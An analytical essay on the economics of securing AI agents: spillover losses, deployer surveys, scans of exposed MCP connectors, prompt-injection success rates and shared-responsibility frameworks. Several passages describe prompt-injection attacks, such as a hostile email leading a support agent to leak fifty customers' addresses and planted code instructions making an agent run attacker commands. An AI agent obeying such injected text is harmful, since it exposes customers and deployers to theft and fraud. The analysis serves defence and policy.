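No comparable measurements exist yet for agents, but economists have traced how losses spread from an earlier attack. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made computers unusable. It entered through a tampered version of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine used for tax reporting. It then spread by itself through company networks, taking passwords from computers that lacked a recent security update and using them to reach computers that had the update. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. NotPetya spread both through a shared component and from machine to machine.

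Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx. The eight reported costs of about $1.8 billion. The researchers used a database of almost a million business relationships to find these companies' customers, and examined the customers' profits. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times the eight companies' own costs.

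That makes γ, the ratio of external to private loss, about 4. For the firm in the earlier example that chose to spend $60,000 on security, the best amount for everyone would be about $258,000, so the firm would be spending 77% less than that.

A γ of 4 is probably too high for most agent deployers. NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattack in history when the study appeared, stopped the operations of very large suppliers, while a data leak at the kitchen retailer would not stop production at other firms. The estimate also counts customers' lost profits, some of which their competitors may have gained. But the study left out private companies, hospitals, government agencies and every firm in Ukraine, so it does not capture the full harm on either side of the ratio.

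The losses were also limited. They fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers, and the researchers found no significant effect on the suppliers of the companies hit or on the customers' own customers. Affected customers drew on cash and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment. Many later added suppliers or dropped the ones that had failed them, so the companies hit bore some of the cost in lost business. The damage at the advertising group WPP was only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

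In slides that share the title of the study they discuss, *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) distinguishes several ways for losses to spread between firms. A firm that stops working buys and sells less, it may give its customers less credit, and its computers may infect theirs. The study mainly measured the effects of interrupted business. Agents that hold credentials for other firms' systems, or exchange messages with other firms' agents, add new ways for an infection to spread between firms. If deployers come to depend on a few agent platforms with no ready substitute, they could also suffer, as customers with few alternative suppliers did in the study.

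### How much has happened so far?

The public record gives sceptics a good case. The agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 affected hundreds of organisations at most, and the firms involved contained them within hours or weeks. The worms described above spread only in laboratories.

Britain's NCSC has also found little that is technically new. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, although the NCSC's head expected one.

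Three weeks later, the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), about criminals who use AI agents to carry out attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its main findings. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, across several sectors. But the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, the tools gave attackers no new capability, and the activity was noisy enough to detect easily. Established good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen.

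That assessment may soon be out of date. The NCSC itself warned that future tools might be stealthier. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

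The November assessment also concerns attackers who use agents, mostly against ordinary weaknesses such as forgotten keys. It is strong evidence about cheap, large-scale attacks and suggests basic precautions still work against them. It is much weaker evidence about worms that spread through prompt injection, which, the NCSC has said elsewhere, nobody can fully prevent.

A few years without a breach cannot rule out a rare common failure. In the example with one shared flaw, 99 years in 100 pass without one. However, someone could use the same argument to defend any alarming prediction, so the case for correlated failure has to rest on evidence that deployers share components and weaknesses. That evidence is fairly good, but there is still little evidence that a failure would spread widely from agent to agent, because nobody has measured how many other agents a typical agent can reach.

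The NCSC found that good practice would have stopped nearly all these attacks, so effective defences were available. The attacks succeeded because the victims had not adopted them, whether through ignorance, through misjudgement or because the losses would fall on someone else.

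## What can deployers fix, and how many do?

The kitchen retailer can harden its support agent in six main ways. It can narrow the agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials, keep strangers' text away from powerful tools, limit outgoing connections, require human approval for risky actions, and keep logs along with a quick way to cut off access. If the economic models are right, firms will tend to neglect the measures that mainly protect other people.

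The most detailed figures on what firms do come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the answers that 228 IT and security professionals gave in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling what agents can access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

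### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, whatever an attacker persuades the model to write. They take some time to set up, and if they are tight, the agent fails on unusual requests. For example, an agent that can look up only the sender's own orders cannot help a daughter who writes about her father's. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter approach in which an agent receives each permission only when a task needs it and loses it right afterwards. This is awkward for recurring jobs, which are much of what people want agents to do.

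Who benefits from a restriction depends on which permission it limits. A cap on refunds protects the retailer's money, while a limit on lookups mostly protects customers. A firm could truthfully report that it restricts its agents even if it restricts only the actions that endanger the firm itself.

In Baron's survey, only 18% said that agents typically have their own permissions. Another 11% said that agents use a shared account, and 23% said that an agent gets the permissions of the person making the request, so an agent working for a finance manager can do whatever the manager can. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations, published by the security company Cequence and a research firm. Only 33% of the organisations gave agents no more access than their tasks required.

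Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A token stolen at a random point in its life remains usable for half that life on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The Drift thieves used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Shorter lifetimes would have hindered them only if they could not get fresh tokens from the same place.

Baron also asked how long it takes to set up and maintain credentials for a typical agent. Forty per cent of respondents said three days or less, 27% said longer and the rest did not know. That is not much time for one agent, but Baron suggests it may be enough to tempt organisations to take shortcuts such as shared accounts and long-lived credentials. About 20% of respondents renewed credentials continuously or for each use, and 17% did so daily or weekly. A third did not know how often their organisation renewed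 them.

A short-lived token protects whoever owns the data or money it gives access to. The retailer partly protects itself by using such tokens, but a company like Salesloft, which held keys to its customers' systems, mostly protects its customers.

### Hostile text and outgoing connections

The retailer could also separate the software that reads email from the software that acts on it. A model with no tools could read each message and fill in a form with the order number and the type of complaint. A second program would receive only the form, which has no field for a request to send fifty addresses to an outside mailbox.

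The Frontier Model Forum describes a more flexible design called CaMeL. It turns the user's command into a small program, and the software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from. Text from an email can then supply a value, such as an order number, but cannot silently change the command.

Both designs take work to build, and a form makes the agent less useful when a customer asks for something its designers did not foresee. A sender can still lie about a broken blender. But the separation protects both the retailer and its customers, because the same kind of hostile email could ask for a refund or for other people's addresses. The closest figure in Baron's survey is the 32% who check sensitive actions while the agent is running, a category that could include many other techniques.

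Limits on outgoing connections stop a hijacked agent from sending records to an attacker's server or attacking another company. A support agent needs to reach only a few services, so a list of permitted destinations should be easy to write and maintain. An agent that researches products across the web cannot work from a short list. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers block such agents from automatically visiting web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker can create an address that contains stolen data.

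Of the six measures, this one probably helps outsiders the most relative to how much it helps the deployer, especially on a machine that holds no secrets. A model that answers without a login gives an attacker free computing power and possibly a way into other systems. Attackers look for such models, and the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded repeated requests for language models on a server that had none.

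### Approval, logs and revocation

Human approval can stop a harmful action before it happens if the reviewer notices the problem. On the earlier assumptions, checking all 200 of the agent's daily lookups and messages would cost the retailer about £12,000 a year, while checking only the five riskiest each day would cost about £300. With fewer requests, reviewers may also be less likely to approve them without reading them carefully.

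The retailer decides which actions count as risky. If it relies on its own risk register, a reviewer will see large refunds but may never see a message giving a supplier new bank details. In Baron's survey, 53% of respondents reported human approval or review for sensitive actions.

Logs can shorten an attack and show who needs a warning, though they cannot prevent the first theft. They take storage space and someone's time to read them. Outsiders may benefit most from the warnings. Context.ai's users, for example, would have benefited if anyone had noticed the theft of their tokens sooner. Many firms would struggle to reconstruct such an attack, since only 32% of Baron's respondents could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

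Revocation also depends on how a firm set up its agents. Some 43% of respondents had agents that used a shared account, and disabling that account would interrupt everything else that relies on it. About half said they would revoke a misbehaving agent's tokens to limit its access, but only 29% were very confident they could cut off an agent quickly.

The table shows who benefits from each measure and how many firms report using it. The figure for narrow permissions comes from Lagonsin, and the others come from Baron.

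| Safeguard | Who benefits most | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The deployer or outsiders, depending on the permission | 33% |
| Short-lived credentials | Whoever owns what the credential opens | 37% renew at least weekly |
| Separating hostile text from tools | Both | No figure |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Mostly outsiders | No figure |
| Human approval | Usually the deployer, which chooses the actions | 53% |
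| Revoking tokens | Both | 49% |

These figures fit the economic prediction only loosely. Human approval is the most common measure in the table, even though it takes staff time every day. This may be because deployers can direct it at their own risks, but it may also be because it needs little engineering. A better test would compare how many firms cap refunds with how many restrict outgoing connections, but neither survey provides those numbers.

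### Reading the headline figures

Baron reports that 74% of organisations agree that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of those agreed only "somewhat". This is an opinion about agents in general, not the result of an audit. Baron also reports that 22% said they apply their access rules to agents "very consistently" and another 32% said "mostly". Since 18% of the organisations did not use agents at all, some respondents were presumably describing controls they had never needed.

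IBM (2025) found that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for AI. The Ponemon Institute carried out the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it. The study covered 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches of any kind between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving AI, so the 97% amounts to roughly 76 organisations. Without knowing how many of the others had such controls, we can't tell whether lacking them made an AI breach more likely.

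In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of the 602 organisations with data breaches had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. Across the whole sample, 40% used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, about 48% of the organisations without an AI-related breach had controls, compared with 8% of those with one. That gap suggests that the controls help, but firms with good controls are probably careful in other ways too, and a breach may lead a firm to judge its earlier controls more harshly.

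The causes of these breaches often included familiar problems, such as compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. Deployers can address many of these without improving the model. They also have a financial reason to do so, since incidents involving prompt injection cost the breached organisations an average of $5.89 million.

### What researchers found by scanning

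Scans avoid the problem of self-reporting because researchers look at real systems. Many agents reach their tools through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic published in 2024. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 of these connectors on the public internet on 28 April 2026, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys, which maps devices and services on the internet, only began collecting this data on 24 April, so better coverage probably explains much of the increase.

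MCP lets operators run servers without requiring a login. Censys inferred from tool names that 1,056 services offered direct database queries and 687 offered control over a computer system. About 90 advertised a tool with a name such as "run_command". Censys did not try any of these tools, and suspected that one server full of apparent passwords and keys was a decoy for attackers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, contacted 7,973 live connectors and found that 41% offered their tools without a login. Most of the open connectors they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system that its operator had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

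Padilla (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Exposed by Design*. Of 414 connectors tested in July 2026, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the system for granting access that Drift's connections used. Some may have required a fixed key instead. Counting every connector without OAuth would put Zhou and colleagues' figure at about 70%. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg found that all 119 connectors in a hand-checked sample listed their tools to anyone who asked, but a connector that lists its tools may still refuse to run them.

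Padilla also found that 42% of the connectors confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes this to rapid deployment without security review, but many may have been short experiments. Even an experiment can be useful to attackers if it runs commands for strangers, as the open service on Modal did. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes connectors that require no login and use stored credentials to give visitors access to the operator's other systems.

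Connectors that require a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 connectors that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in each, most often in how the connector registered new client programs. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers could fully test only these 119 of the 2,428 connectors with OAuth, so the sample may not be typical. A deployer can refuse to use someone else's flawed connector but usually can't repair it.

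Safe defaults can also fail if they are inconvenient. OpenClaw, the agent program that the altered Cline release installed, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default. Yet Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 copies exposed to the internet on 31 January 2026. According to longform.social, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 in February, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March using a different method. An exposed copy may still ask for a password, so none of these figures counts only the agents that a stranger could control.

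Scans also miss connectors inside private company networks, so their percentages describe only what attackers can find on the internet. The share of all deployments with the same weaknesses may be very different.

### How often prompt injection still works

Deployers can reduce their risk by choosing a model that is harder to trick. AI developers now publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and later for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) gives the figure for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures for three versions of GPT-5.6.

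| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Web browser | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
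| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with extra safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Hostile text in material the agent reads | Rate per attempt | 2.9% to 3.8% |

The setting can affect an agent's security more than the model does. The same version of Claude resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a computer through its screen. The extra safeguards also made a large difference to the browser agent, so a deployer needs to know whether its set-up includes them.

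Persistent attackers succeed more often, but some tasks seem to resist even repeated attempts. After 200 attempts to hijack Opus 4.6 through the screen, 21% of attacks still had not succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts.

Low success rates can still produce many victims. If a criminal sent one hostile email to each of ten thousand support agents, a 0.5% success rate would mean 50 hijacked agents, and a 3% rate would mean 300. These figures are only illustrations, because the tests do not measure the chance of a breach in real use. The harm would depend mostly on what each deployer had allowed its agent to do.

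Developers are also hard to compare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, covered only known attacks on connectors, according to VentureBeat, while Anthropic reported results for several settings. Even one developer's results can be hard to compare over time. Digital Applied gives a 2.09% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding, although the rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero in its coding test. The later attacks may have been better.

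Outside tests offer a partial check. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Developers have since released newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best current attack success rate may be lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable across settings, and the same is true of prompt-injection tests.

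### Can deployers make up for a flaw in the model?

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that the flaw is built into the models. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by asking them to check outside code for security problems. Instructions planted in the code led an agent to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite existing protections.

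AI Now believes developers cannot fix this confusion of data with instructions within current designs. Deployers can reduce the danger by limiting an agent's autonomy, but they "will struggle to fully resolve" it. AI Now also doubts that human approval will help when reviewers are hurried or tired of requests. It advises against letting any agent that reads untrusted material run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems.

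The Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have a commercial interest in wider use of agents, recommends that developers, toolmakers, deployers and users all provide layers of protection. Some layers are probabilistic, such as filters that catch most hostile text. Others are deterministic, such as a refund limit inside the payment service. The forum accepts that detecting attacks is not enough, and says that deterministic controls can limit the damage a successful attack does.

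Both organisations therefore expect some attacks to get past the model. They differ on whether an agent can remain useful after a deployer limits the damage it can do. That probably depends on the agent's job. The retailer's agent doesn't need to run code, and it can do most of its work with access to one customer's orders and a capped refund tool. With those limits, an attacker who hijacked it would gain little. AI Now might still object to its connection to the customer database, but the agent would be much less dangerous than it would be without limits.

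AI Now's case is stronger for agents that must run unfamiliar code or move freely around the web. A deployer can put a coding agent in a container without credentials or outside connections, but many developers want the agent to download components and publish its work. The more of this access the deployer allows, the more it relies on the model to resist hostile text. In national security, AI Now's main concern, even a very low failure rate could be unacceptable.

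### What a deployer can remove at reasonable cost

The invented risk register from earlier illustrates how much of the risk cheap limits could remove, and how much of that a self-interested retailer would choose to remove. Suppose each limit below prevents 80% of one kind of attack and costs £500 a year.

| Limit | Attack it prevents | Retailer saves | Others save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap refunds | Fake refunds | £8,000 | £0 |
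| Look up only the sender's orders | Copying the customer list | £3,200 | £4,800 |
| Reply only to the sender | Fraud against suppliers | £160 | £8,000 |
| Block unneeded connections | Attacks on other companies | £32 | £9,600 |

The retailer would cap refunds and restrict lookups, which would also spare its customers some harm. It would not spend money on restricting replies or blocking connections, although those two limits would together cost £1,000 and prevent £17,792 of expected losses. The numbers are made up, but the pattern would hold wherever a cheap limit prevents attacks that barely affect the deployer.

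For a narrow agent like this one, a deployer can cheaply remove much of the harm that comes from giving it more access than its job requires. Examples of such access are open endpoints, borrowed staff accounts, tokens that last for months and connections the agent doesn't need. The NCSC's finding about established good practice supports this, as do the ordinary causes that IBM found behind many AI-related breaches.

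Misuse of access that the agent does need is harder to prevent. An agent that pays refunds will sometimes pay a false claim, as a human clerk would. Flaws in a connector or platform may also be beyond the deployer's control. Tight limits make an agent that does open-ended work much less useful. In such cases the deployer may have to choose between accepting the risk and not using the agent.

### Ignorance as well as incentives

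Many of the weaknesses that researchers found endanger the deployer as much as anyone else. A company gains nothing by leaving its customer records open to strangers, so a lapse like that looks more like ignorance or haste than a decision to let others bear the loss.

The surveys also suggest that many firms have less control over their agents than they think. Lagonsin reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, although only a third enforced such limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that most organisations had agents they had not known about. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, in a survey commissioned by the agent-security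 company Zenity. Companies that sell security products benefit from such findings, but the scans provide independent evidence that basic mistakes are common.

A warning would probably persuade a company to close off its own customer records, but it probably wouldn't persuade a deployer to secure its machine if the deployer loses nothing by leaving it open.

Ignorance and weak incentives can also reinforce each other. Finding every agent and checking its access takes effort, and a firm has less reason to make that effort if most of the harm would fall on others. IBM's 2026 study found that more than half of breached organisations planned to invest in security and governance tools for AI. This suggests that firms respond to their own losses, but a firm whose agent harmed only outsiders might never learn of the harm.

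## What do shared-responsibility models settle, and what do they leave out?

A deployer may leave out a safeguard because it assumes a supplier already provides it. Cloud companies try to prevent this by publishing shared-responsibility models, which divide security tasks between a provider and its customers. In 2026 several organisations described how to divide the work of securing AI agents. A clear division helps if nobody knew who was responsible for a safeguard, but it may not help if a deployer knows it is responsible and would rather not pay.

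### The cloud formula

Usually, the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures what it puts there. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) applies the same rule to agents. Under this rule, the provider has still done its part if a customer leaves its own files open to the public, as the data firm Deep Root Analytics did with 198 million American voter records in 2017. Modal's statement that its platform was not compromised also fits this division of responsibility.

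How responsibility is divided between the two parties depends on the product. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three arrangements. The kitchen retailer could use any of them for its support agent.

| What the retailer buys | What the provider secures | What the retailer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Hardware, storage and networks | The operating system, the model, its guardrails and the monitoring |
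| A managed AI platform | The machines, the catalogue of models and some basic guardrails | The agent's design, its safety systems and its connections to other software |
| A finished support agent | Nearly all the technology, including the agent's design | The agent's settings, the data it receives and the rules for using it |

The provider takes on more work as the product becomes more complete, but the customer always makes the decisions about its own data. CoSAI also divides accountability for the text a model reads. The developer of a finished agent is accountable for its standing instructions, while the customer is accountable for the raw input in all three arrangements. For a support agent, that input seems to include emails from strangers.

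### Three versions for AI agents

CoSAI approved its shared-responsibility framework on 26 May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: the business that uses it, the information it handles, the application, the platform and the model. CoSAI wants each component to have exactly one accountable party. In such schemes, the accountable party answers for a task and the responsible party carries it out. For example, CoSAI makes the deployer accountable for managing access, but makes the platform provider responsible for much of the work.

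The Cloud Security Alliance published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) a month later. It builds on the Alliance's catalogue of 247 security objectives for AI, which has five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that orchestrates services, the application provider and the customer. The new model applies those objectives to a ten-layer description of an agent and introduces an Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does. For the retailer's support agent, that would presumably be the retailer.

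Anthropic had already described an agent's four parts (model, tools, harness and environment) in its March submission to NIST. Pik says Anthropic makes the provider responsible for the model and the deployer responsible for the other three parts, but Anthropic does not name an owner for each part. It says model developers still have work to do on resisting attacks, and it lists practices for deployers, such as granting agents as little access as possible. In a later article for the public, Anthropic says security depends on "choices made by every party involved".

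Pik's division is also too simple. A retailer that buys a finished agent may not be able to change the agent's harness, and the maker of a remotely hosted connector controls its code. Pik is chief technology officer of Backslash, which sells software for securing the three parts that Pik assigns to deployers.

The table compares how the three organisations treat four tasks that matter for agents.

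| | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Model provider, platform, application developer and deployer each answer for their own defences | Agent Owner answers for the outcome | Model provider trains and filters; the others add defences |
| Access scopes | Deployer accountable; platform supplies the controls | The same | Deployer grants the least access needed; tools should allow narrow grants |
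| Connectors | Application developer accountable; deployer does part of the work | The same | Trusted parties vet them; users test unvetted ones in a sandbox |
| Monitoring | Deployer watches what the agent does; agent platform supplies the means | The same | Deployer watches for unusual behaviour and keeps logs |

None of these documents is binding by itself. CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance publish guidance that companies can adopt or ignore. Anthropic was responding to a request for comments that NIST announced in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. It asked NIST to focus on measurement and information sharing because mandatory designs could quickly become outdated. Anthropic also has an interest in that advice, since any mandate might apply to it.

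### One permission, several answers

Suppose the retailer buys a ready-made support agent from a software firm. The firm's connector requests permission to read the whole customer database, although the agent needs only one customer's records at a time. A manager at the retailer approves the request. When the blender email with the invisible instructions arrives, the agent sends fifty customers' names and addresses to a stranger.

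CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection leads a customer-service chatbot to expose personal data. Applied to the retailer, its answer has four parts:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for such attacks, and for documenting that weakness.
- The platform answers for keeping the damage from spreading through its infrastructure.
- The software firm answers for checking inputs and for the controls that should have kept the agent away from other customers' records.
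- The retailer answers for classifying its data, deciding which records the agent could reach and having a plan for incidents.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, the retailer could give some of these tasks to the software firm but would still answer for the leak. Anthropic's advice also implies that the retailer is mainly responsible, because it granted more access than the task required, although the database may not have offered narrower access.

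All three therefore hold the retailer at least partly to blame for the broad grant, and none would accept the model's weakness as an excuse. They differ over the software firm. CoSAI gives it a substantial share of accountability, while the Alliance leaves final accountability with the Agent Owner.

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is hard to apply here. It works if a failure involves separate controls, such as the model's training and the platform's isolation. But here the software firm decides what its connector can read and the retailer decides what the agent may read, which are almost the same permission. Each could argue that the other should have narrowed it.

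The division of responsibility also changes with the agent's independence. CoSAI uses six levels, from a system that only provides information to one that acts across many areas without supervision. If a person starts every action, the deployer or user is accountable for it. As the agent needs less approval, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer, and at the highest levels the developer shares it with the company that supplies the agent platform. This sharing departs from CoSAI's own rule. The deployer still has to set the agent's limits and provide a way to stop it, but can hand over some accountability for its actions by choosing a more independent agent.

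A broad grant of access can cause harm even without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that cannot open the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information it is allowed to read. NIST's definition of a security incident covers events "without lawful authority", and Anthropic points out that this agent arguably had authority for everything it did. All seven examples in NIST's guide to handling incidents begin with an attacker. A company that follows the guide closely might therefore assign every task and still not recognise this leak as an incident.

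### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by MIT researchers, also asked who should answer for AI risks, and its experts put more of the responsibility on model providers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

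Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For example, 103 claimed expertise in weaknesses of AI systems and attacks on them. They scored each party's responsibility from 1 to 5, considering whether it ought to act, whether it could and how much it contributed to the harm. They also scored how vulnerable each party was. The researchers counted a result as a consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and most participants chose the median itself.

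Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Deployers received moderate to high scores for many risks. People affected by AI who might never use it scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all. One participant wrote that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

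AI security seems to follow a similar pattern. NHI Mgmt Group, which offers training in managing the identities of software and agents, reports that participants in a study agreed that developers should have primary responsibility and rated users' responsibility much lower. It relied on another company's summary of the study. NHI Mgmt Group objects that a developer shapes an agent's initial behaviour but does not continuously monitor which tools each customer's agent uses. It would give responsibility to whoever can limit the agent's access and stop it while it is running.

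The objection is reasonable for the retailer's permission, which the model provider never saw, and the study does not really contradict it. The study's security category covers flaws in models, development tools and hardware as well as deployed systems, so a high score for developers does not mean they should check every customer's settings. The researchers also acknowledge that their scores do not separate what a party should do from what it can do.

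The sample may also have skewed the results. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer is known, only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI, and those companies received some of the highest responsibility scores. The experts specialised in AI risk, so they may have been more worried than others who know the technology well. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not settle.

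Saeri and colleagues found it unsurprising that the people responsible for preventing harm differ from those vulnerable to it. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, while engineers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing one. In aviation, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people who can prevent harm. They argue that similar mechanisms for AI are new or missing. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none acts on it.

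### What competition adds

Model providers and deployers may have commercial reasons to do their share without such pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, from October 2026, models one company that provides an AI model to several competing firms. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee for using the model.
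3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

AI lowers each firm's production costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a travel agency's customers bad legal advice. The firm pays for these accidents through fines or a damaged reputation. More safety training makes them rarer. If n is the provider's amount of training data and k is the firm's, the firm's accident cost for each unit it produces is:

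b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here b measures how costly accidents are to the firm, and β how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits the firm's tasks less well than the firm's own data. The firm then adds just enough training to reach a target, T:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of training data. If the provider does more training, firms do correspondingly less, but total training never falls. Requiring more of the provider therefore shifts work away from the firms, and total safety rises only once the provider alone exceeds the firms' target.

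The main result is that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and β equal to 1, the paper's formulas give each firm a target about 53% higher than the one that would maximise the industry's profit.

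The provider, however, may invest too little. Its work benefits every firm, but the fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit. Suppose it charges subscriptions, has the same bargaining power as each firm, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms are adding their own training, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Each firm then pays to make up the difference, although the provider could have done much of that work once for all of them.

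The paper does not show that competition makes deployers too careful. Its measure of market welfare adds the firms' and provider's profits to the benefit that consumers get from the goods they buy, but does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Even so, in the example with five firms, their target is about 3% below the level that maximises this measure, although fiercer competition could push it above that level. An appendix considers harm to consumers, but not to people who don't buy the firms' products, such as a stranger whose address leaks.

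If accidents hurt only such strangers and nobody fines or blames the firm, b is zero. The formula then gives a target of zero as well, which leaves no incentive for competition to strengthen. The provider would not invest in extra safety either, because the firms would not pay for it. If b were already above zero and a regulator introduced fines that doubled it, the firms' target would rise by about 41% when β is 1.

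The paper covers ordinary errors rather than break-ins or catastrophes. It assumes that all the firms have the same costs and that regulators can enforce rules perfectly. Minimum standards never reduce total safety in this model, but very strict ones could lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

### The person outside the contract

The shared-responsibility models have a similar gap. They divide tasks among the companies that build, sell and use an agent. CoSAI describes eight kinds of participant and the Cloud Security Alliance five, but neither list includes a past customer whose address is still in the retailer's database. The models reasonably give that person no task, but they also give them no claim against a participant who neglected one.

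In its submission, Anthropic considers one group of outsiders, the owners of websites that agents visit. It says they should be able to recognise an agent and tell it how to treat their content. That would help them manage visits from agents that identify themselves, but it would not compensate them for an attack.

CoSAI acknowledges this limit. Its framework names who is accountable and what evidence they should keep, but leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI advises organisations to put remedies in their contracts with suppliers. If the retailer did so, the software firm might have to compensate it for the leak. But the fifty people whose addresses leaked did not sign that contract, and would usually need another legal basis for a claim.

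How much this matters depends on the safeguard. With the invented figures given earlier, the retailer gains from restricting its agent to the sender's own orders. If the retailer leaves out this limit because it thinks the software firm has already applied it, a clear division of tasks is enough to get the retailer to add the limit for its own benefit, and outsiders will gain too.

Restricting replies and blocking unneeded connections, by contrast, mostly protect other people. A framework can make the retailer accountable for both, but adopting them would still cost the retailer a net £808 a year. The criticism that these models ignore outsiders is therefore strong for safeguards that mainly benefit other people, and much weaker where companies have misunderstood who should do what.

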